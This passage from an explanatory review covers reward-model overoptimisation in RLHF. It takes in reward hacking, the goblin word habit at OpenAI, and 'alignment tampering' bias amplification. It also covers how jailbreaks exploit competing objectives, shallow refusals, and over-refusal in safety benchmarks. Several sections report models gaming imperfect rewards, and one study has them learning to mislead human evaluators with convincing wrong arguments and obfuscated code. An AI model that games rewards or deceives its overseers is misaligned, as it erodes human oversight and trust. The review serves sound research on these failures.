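The formula sets two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. A policy that stays close to the reference policy can shift only a little probability towards the best answers, which limits the gain to sigma × √(2K). For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92 sigma, and with a perfect reward model the gain would be 1.77 sigma. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a set exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the size of the set.

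A developer should therefore let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would increase the gain by less than 3%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two results are too close to show which logarithmic formula is better. For the larger models, the square-root formula fit better when the labels contained no noise.

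The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, at least for a fixed kind of data. But a model again supplied all the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one. The rule still needs testing with human labels and with policy training.

The theory also suggests why quality falls in practice instead of leveling off. An ideal reward model would score each answer at its expected quality given the data, so an unfamiliar answer would get an average score and training would not push the policy toward it. But actual reward models can give unfamiliar answers very high scores.

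### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately. Whether it succeeds depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error and studies the error's distribution. The distribution has a heavy tail, rather than a light one like a bell curve's, if the chance of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

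With heavy tails, a policy can earn a very high average reward by producing an extremely overrated output very occasionally. Suppose that the chance of the reference policy producing an output with a score of at least x is 1/x³, and that ordinary outputs score about 0:

| Score of the overrated output | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
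|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 |

Each new policy raises the average reward by 10, and the more extreme one incurs a smaller penalty. A policy could gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence by choosing ever more extreme outputs. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so their average quality would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an average gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

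When the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For example, a bias toward padding produces larger errors for answers that contain more padding.

They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text that the larger model overrated found nothing useful to a policy. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

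So there is little sign that heavy tails make the KL penalty fail in such models. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy might not learn the exploit, because it learns from its own samples and will rarely produce a one-in-a-billion output. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that other policies can also earn high rewards. Capping the reward would rule out the problem.

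*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another possible solution, which is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure more sensitive to outputs that the reference policy almost never gives. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratios themselves and then takes the logarithm. For the two policies in the table, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme policy gets a larger penalty. In experiments that used deliberately heavy-tailed rewards or attacked the reward with particular words, Rényi penalties limited extreme scores better than KL penalties did. The advantage may be smaller for ordinary reward models if their tails are light.

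### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also have a slight, persistent error that affects ordinary outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

Most mentions of "goblin" came from one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and under the one called "Nerdy", the model was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. The word was about 78 times as common per response with "Nerdy" as without it.

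OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher. The company had wanted playful language but had unknowingly rewarded these particular words. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the score came from a reward model trained on human preferences or from some other kind of judge.

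The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them. The model's outputs also went into later training data, which could make these words even more common. In the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

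In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention them.

Comparing rewards for the same tasks gives strong evidence that the reward signal favoured these words. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, since it consists of two rates rising together and the contents of later training data. OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward signal, which would show how much of the habit came from it.

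The word "goblin" is easy to count and mostly harmless. A habit without a distinctive word, such as a slightly more confident tone, could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice. Complaints from users and staff led to the investigations, after OpenAI's ordinary evaluations and training metrics had not pointed to the problem.

### When the better answers also carry a bias

A reward can strengthen an unwanted habit even if nobody likes the habit and the raters judge every pair correctly, because anything that regularly accompanies good answers can be rewarded along with them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested how large this effect can be.

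The researchers built a link between quality and bias into a starting model. On certain prompts, its better answers tended to mention "AI", whether or not the word was relevant, and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the rankings as preference data.

In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. People who judged answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. The reward model trained on its rankings still gave the higher score to the version with the word in 77% of matched pairs.

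Optimisation then amplified the bias. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16 sampling. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better, so a developer tracking only quality would have thought the training had succeeded. Best-of-N sampling amplified nine other built-in biases too, including biases towards sexist claims and promoting particular brands.

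Further tests showed that the bias increased because it was linked with answer quality. Best-of-16 raised the bias from 11% to 33% when biased answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

Replacing the reward model did not stop the bias from growing as long as the policy still linked the word to good answers. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had not been trained on this policy's outputs and that scored matched answers higher without the word. Best-of-N sampling with these models still amplified the bias, because few of the policy's good answers lacked the word. In the opposite test, they trained two ordinary models against a biased reward model. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, much less than when both the policy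 and the reward model were affected.

Alignment tampering requires no awareness or intention from the model, though the name may suggest scheming against its training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link ever arises without anyone building it in. Weaker links are plausible. For example, a well-informed model's answers might also share a political slant or a habit of phrasing, and raters who choose the better answers would reward that slant or habit too.

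### Exploited scores in video

Video generators can exploit other weaknesses in a reward model, since a clip can look impressive and still show a hand with six fingers or a ball that falls upwards. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to detect deformed bodies and violations of physics. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail, and the researchers trained the models on pairs of one pass and one fail, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

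This loss requires a pass to score higher than a fail but does not constrain how two passes score relative to each other. Four acceptable videos might score 1, 1, 1 and 5, where the fourth shares an irrelevant feature with many passes. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score above their group's average, which is 2 here, so training would push the generator towards the fourth video and away from three equally acceptable ones.

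Lian and colleagues added pairs of passes and treated them as ties. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. It is 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 1.55 for a gap of 3, so training pulls the passes together. The researchers then trained the same video generator, HunyuanVideo, with each reward model:

| Training of the generator | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
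|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Reward model without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Reward model with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained with ties roughly doubled the improvement in human fidelity, a measure of whether people in the videos look right. Accuracy on a fixed set of videos is little help in predicting isolated high scores that a generator may later find. Razin and colleagues similarly found that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy.

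Making the scores too uniform also caused problems. Adding a second loss that pushed the reward model towards a plain pass-or-fail verdict left its accuracy at 78% but shrank the average gap between passes and fails by a fifth. The trained generator's motion quality dropped to 0.115, lower than without any ties, because the scores gave it less information for telling slightly better videos from slightly worse ones.

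Both quality measures came from automatic evaluators, and the motion score came from another reward model. The generator could have learned to exploit these evaluators as well. Lian and colleagues infer from the flatter scores and better results that ties reduced exploitation. They did not track human judgements during training, which would have shown whether quality peaked later or higher.

### How well the remedies work

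The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, which preserves the gain already made but cannot raise the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

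A developer needs a measure other than the reward being optimised to decide when to stop training, because that reward keeps rising. About 400 human comparisons between the current policy and an earlier version would measure the win rate to within 5 percentage points. At $0.67 per comparison, each check would cost $268, much less than collecting a training set.

New comparisons of the policy's current outputs can raise the peak, because they train the reward model on the outputs it has started to overrate. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final reward rises by b × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d, and the fourth 0.29 × b × d.

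*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulation that ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to imitate human raters. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, though most methods improved little after the third. A small amount remained after the fourth round in every version tested.

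Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The experiments used very small models and simulated raters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a commercial system.

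New comparisons help less when every good answer has the same flaw. Hahm and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds, and the bias still grew quickly in the second and third. By then nearly all the new answers contained the word, so comparisons between them no longer rewarded it. The bias grew much more slowly in the fifth round, but the answers also improved much more slowly.

Developers can also check a reward score with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give another answer −1, 3 and 4. Both answers average 2, but the disagreement over the second suggests that its average is unreliable. Developers can instead use the lowest score, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the spread. Either rule favours the first answer.

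*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles as an alternative to larger reward models and more data, which also help but are not always affordable. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvement that study got from simply averaging the scores as limited. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

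Ensembles can detect only mistakes on which their members disagree. In the *Alignment Tampering* experiments, all four independent reward models amplified the bias, so combining them would probably have done the same. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one, the bias reached 100%, though the policy beat the starting model more than 90% of the time. Two other methods designed to make reward models ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67%, but the win rates were only 64% and 70%.

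The largest reported reduction in reward hacking, up to 93.6%, was in small grid worlds, a setting far from generative AI. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, achieved it by giving a reward less weight when an ensemble's estimates disagree or when annotators disagree. The paper also reports benefits in simulated robot control. The annotators were synthetic, and the method needs several ratings of the same action, which most preference datasets lack.

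Singha's method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the estimates or the annotators disagree. That is plausible for strange outputs that nobody has rated. The assumption fails when raters share a bias, or when a habit accompanies the answers everyone prefers, because the scores are then wrong even though there is little disagreement.

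## Why can a preference-trained model still be talked into harmful answers?

Developers train assistants to refuse requests for help with crime or abuse, partly by having raters compare refusals with harmful answers. Some prompts, known as jailbreaks, still produce the answers this training should prevent. Users have shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT's first release, and developers have updated their models in response but haven't solved the problem.

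Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes. Competing objectives arise when safety conflicts with a model's other objectives, such as following instructions. Mismatched generalisation arises when a model can interpret a request that is unlike anything in its safety training. Attacks that exploited these causes succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, then the leading models. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so safety training had worked much better on plain requests than against attempts to get round it. The success rates are dated, but both causes can still arise in the way a reward model learns.

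### One score for two aims

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the policy can either comply or refuse:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | +3 | −2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The harmful answer has the higher average score because it is very helpful to the person asking. With a beta of 0.1, a policy that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the harmful one 99% of the time. If each answer's reward were the lower of its two scores instead of their average, the refusal would get the higher reward.

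A reward model trained on pooled comparisons does not take this average exactly. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those judging helpfulness prefer the harmful answer 98% of the time, and those judging harmlessness prefer it 5% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, the harmful answer wins 51.5% of them and scores 0.06 higher than the refusal. If 60% of the comparisons were about harmlessness, the harmful answer would win only 42% and score lower than the refusal.

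The mix of labels can therefore determine whether the reward favours a harmful answer, even if every rater judges correctly. Adding harmlessness labels helps, but it also lowers the scores of useful answers to harmless requests that make some raters uneasy.

### The experiment with pooled labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this conflict on HH-RLHF, where the reward model isn't told whether each label is based on helpfulness or harmlessness. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models into ordinary reward models and two kinds that predict a distribution of scores. One kind predicts a mean and a variance, and the other predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

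The test used 187 jailbreak prompts from Wei and colleagues' data. For each prompt, either ChatGPT or Claude had given a safe answer and the other a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the human rater.

The researchers judged the distributional models' answers first by their average score and then by their first percentile, which is near the bottom of the range. For a bell curve, the first percentile is the average minus 2.33 standard deviations. In the example above, the standard deviation is 2.5 for the harmful answer's two scores and 1 for the refusal's. The first percentiles are about −5.3 for the harmful answer and −2.3 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher.

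| Reward model | Labels used in training | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by lower end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, by lower end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

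The reward model trained only on harmlessness almost always scored the safe response higher, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels restored most of the helpfulness accuracy but raised the number of harmful choices from 7 to 47 out of 187.

The ordinary pooled model made 47 harmful choices. Both distributional models made more than that when judged by their averages, but fewer when judged by the lower end of their predicted distributions. Using the lower end, the ten-value model made 25, about half as many as the ordinary model, with a loss of two points in helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model made 38, and that smaller reduction could be chance.

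The researchers had made the conflict sharper than it is in the original dataset, HH-RLHF. Most of its harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most of its helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests, so reward models trained on the original labels could tell the two apart and apply the matching criterion. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, it agreed with the human label only 63% of the time, so relabelling also added noise. The 25.1% is evidence of what pooling can do, not an estimate for a reward model trained on the original labels. The researchers also did not train a policy with the reward models.

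*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used the same test for a method that keeps many reward functions instead of one. The method creates variants of a reward model's last layer and goes through the comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it drops the variants that get it wrong, unless all of them do. Repeating this in different orders selects variants that fit different parts of the data. Scoring responses by the average of the selected variants' scores gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Using the tenth percentile of those scores instead lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0% and the helpfulness accuracy to 65.7%.

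Choosing by the lower end of the score range did not work with every method. When the same researchers generated the reward functions with an older Bayesian technique, choosing this way reduced the jailbreak rate only from 28.3% to 27.8%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. The approach helps only if the range of scores reflects the conflict between the criteria. The paper's figures for the original methods are identical to those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, so it extends their experiment but does not independently replicate it.

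### Requests that the comparisons do not cover

A reward model that infers the criterion from the prompt can do well on familiar requests but still favor a harmful answer when the request looks ordinary. Suppose it weights the two criteria in the first example by how dangerous the prompt looks. If a request looks clearly dangerous, harmlessness gets 90% of the weight and the refusal scores 2.3 points higher. If an equally harmful request looks ordinary, harmlessness gets only 20% and the harmful answer scores 2.6 points higher. Collecting more comparisons on familiar dangerous prompts would not correct this mistake.

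Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve this problem and might make it worse. A larger model learns to understand more kinds of request from its general training, but the safety data won't cover the additional kinds unless the developer extends it. They also pointed out that a larger size does not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards.

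Tests on altered inputs suggest that coverage is still a problem. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on inputs varied as they might be in real use and found fragile safety judgements in nearly all of the models. For some models, the safety prompts in RewardBench 2 exposed several times as much risk as those in another benchmark, RM-Bench, so a good result on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

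Corrupted feedback can also introduce unsafe behaviour, because training treats a dishonest label like any other. *Alignment Tampering* showed that even honest labels can strengthen a bias that accompanies good answers.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A reward model can also make the opposite mistake by scoring a refusal above a good answer when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. Choosing by the worse score makes this more likely. Suppose a nurse asks which medicines are dangerous together, and a good answer scores +3 for helpfulness but −1.5 for harmlessness because the subject makes some raters uneasy. A refusal again scores −1 and +1. The answer's average is 0.75 higher than the refusal's, but its worse score is 0.5 lower, so choosing by the worse score selects the refusal. The helpfulness test in the pooled-label experiment consisted mostly of ordinary requests, so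 it could easily miss needless refusals like this one.

Reward models score high on safety in the main benchmarks, but those scores do not show how often a model can be talked into harmful answers. On RewardBench 2, the leading reward models picked the right response to safety prompts about 88% to 97% of the time. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one response that does not comply with the request and three that do. If every item follows that format, a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get nearly full marks.

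Some of the benchmark's labels favor needless refusal. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items for review. In one, a user asks for the script of a *Game of Thrones* episode. The response labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one labeled wrong offers a short outline for fan fiction. Six items out of 450 can hardly change a model's score, but the example shows how caution can be mistaken for safety in labeling.

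Safe responses also differ in quality. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2024 that a request about violent crime may need a firm refusal, whereas someone who mentions self-harm also needs care. Their harmlessness test therefore included choices between two harmless responses. Human annotators agreed with its labels 78% of the time, compared with 89% on the original RewardBench, where the choice was between refusing and causing harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the models tested at judging helpfulness, with 84% of pairs right, but it got only 76% right on harmlessness, where GPT-4o led with 81%.

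The broadest recent test is by Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They turned existing datasets on safety, moral norms, ethics and social bias into pairs of responses and ran 27 models on them. They examined five reward models closely, all of which had done well on the original RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
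|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 70.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.5 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 73.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 75.1 |
| Eurus, 7B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 72.1 |

The safety test has 1,183 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. The five reward models still scored the unsafe response higher in 8% to 16% of pairs. Four of the five did worst on discrimination, where their accuracy was 76% to 86%, compared with 90% to 96% on dangerous information. This may be because safety training marks discriminatory answers less clearly as forbidden.

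The ethics averages are misleading because they combine near-perfect results on some kinds of question with near-chance results on others. INF-ORM got 39% of properly matched questions about everyday morality right, but 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. This difference shows how strongly a reward can depend on the form of the request, and it means the low score was not evidence of poor moral judgement.

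The Skywork model looked neutral on social bias overall, choosing the response that went against a stereotype 49% of the time, but it leaned in opposite directions on different topics. It chose that response 36% of the time for gender and 42% for occupations, but 57% for race and 60% for religion. Among 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly favoured the opposite.

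InternLM2 was overly cautious. Given a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one, it preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four models. Its rate fell to about 13% when it was explicitly instructed to continue the text, so the caution depended on how the researchers posed the task.

None of the safety pairs in this test measures needless refusal. Some other tests cover both needless refusals and harmful answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a multilingual version of RewardBench that has separate sets of unsafe prompts to refuse and safe prompts to answer. For finished assistants, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a collection of 80,000 prompts for detecting needless refusal, along with toxic prompts for detecting models that answer everything. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that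 when an older test, XSTest, was used to compare GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models, GPT-4 struck the best balance, while others refused too much or too little. Developers need to measure both errors because a model can avoid either one by refusing everything or nothing.

### What the reward does not explain

A policy can be unsafe even if its reward model always scores refusals above harmful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes an answer's first few tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time. They compared the token predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their base versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. The predictions differed sharply at the start of the answers and much less later.

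A short refusal at the start is often enough to make the rest of an answer safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused. Safety training can therefore produce good results on normal tests by teaching the model little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

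The cause is that policy training uses answers sampled from the policy itself. Suppose a policy opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 when it gets a harmful request. Only about ten of 10,000 training answers to such requests will begin any other way, so the policy is hardly trained to recover from a bad start. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it is also averaged over the policy's own answers. Training the model to imitate human examples leaves the same gap, because people don't naturally write answers that start to help with something harmful and then refuse.

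In principle, the RLHF objective covers these cases, because its exact solution reweights every possible answer, including those that start badly and then turn back. Suppose the reference policy turns back 1% of the time after a bad start, and turning back scores 3 points higher than continuing. With a beta of 0.5, the exact solution would turn back 80% of the time. Training by sampling can fall far short of this, even with a perfect reward model. An actual reward model may also score answers that turn back unreliably, because its training data contains few of them.

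Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of safety training further into the answer and often improved resistance to attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from a staged version of DPO. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO. The gain extended past the opening of the answer, with average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rising from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0 under the staged version.

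A model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal state contains information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal state distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers get longer. The signal is strongest at the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn, and much weaker in the words of the answer itself.

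Given these findings, reward learning can explain only some harmful answers. Pooled criteria and missing comparisons can make the reward favour harmful answers. Shallow refusals can arise even when the reward is correct, and they depend partly on how the model learned to continue text in its original training. Qi and colleagues also note that further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even though the reward model stays the same.

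### Separate scores, written rules and filters

If the conflict comes from combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, a developer can score them separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) has raters judge each one separately, and trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The policy is then trained to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Training subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score, and raises the multiple whenever average harm exceeds the limit.

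If the harm score is the harmlessness score with its sign reversed, the harmful answer in the first example has a harm score of 2 and the refusal has −1. The refusal scores higher overall once the multiple is above 4/3. At a multiple of 2, the harmful answer scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the refusal scores −1 + 2 = 1. But a limit on the average harm score still allows individual failures. With a limit of 0, the policy could give the harmful answer a third of the time, because the refusals would offset it. A limit of −0.9 would reduce that share to about 3%.

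Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, unlike their distributional method, separate scores require the developer to know which criterion each rater applied. When the developer knows this, separate scores have the clearer advantage, because the developer can choose how much harm to tolerate instead of leaving it to the mix of labels. But the harm model also learns from comparisons, so it can still misjudge requests unlike those in its training data.

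Written rules can cover a new kind of request without a new set of human comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers used a language model to check answers against simple statements, such as whether an answer refuses or lectures the user, and adjusted the reward according to the results. Rules can also penalise needless refusal. The judging instructions in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* do this for safe requests, while calling for a prompt, clear refusal of unsafe ones. Those instructions are for evaluating answers, not training a policy, but training rules would share one of their weaknesses. Each request must first be classified as safe or unsafe, and a disguised request may get the wrong set of rules.

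Filters work outside the policy, checking the user's request, the finished answer or both. A filter is not bound by the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in the policy's reward, and one that reads the whole answer can catch harm that appears after a safe-looking start. The developer can also update it without retraining the policy. If the policy fails on 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%, then 0.5% of them get through, assuming the two fail independently. But an unfamiliar kind of request may defeat both.

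Filters can also block many harmless requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Reducing these false alarms without missing more harmful requests requires a filter that interprets requests more accurately, and such a filter costs more to run. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter can miss a harmful request that the model can interpret.

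## Does a high reward mean a helpful, appropriate or creative answer?

Most requests don't raise safety concerns, so the reward should simply favour the better answer. But raters judge from a prompt and two outputs. They seldom know who sent the prompt, they don't see what happens to someone who follows the advice, and they can't tell whether the model gives everyone else the same reply. Without that information, they can miss much of what makes an answer appropriate, helpful or creative.

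### Wrong answers that convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a coding model of the same size wrote Python code to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers for the reading task and had a full set of tests for the programs.

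The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and once with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

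For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each output. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
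|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more often than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was making less effort.

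The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own, which even incorrect programs could pass. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluators wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators could find the mistake because its layout was clear. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

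Researchers have often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could not check an answer against the passage. The policy received a passage cut to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the cut examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

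They then repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, giving both models the full passage, using the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, though the fall in the original experiment also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

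The rerun covered only one of the three rewards and had no human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In a reply published with the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's group says that many training systems cut long inputs. The group says it withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents.

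The second point is fair for raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage too. The experiment is good evidence of what training does when the reward can't depend on correctness, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary RLHF meets that condition. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

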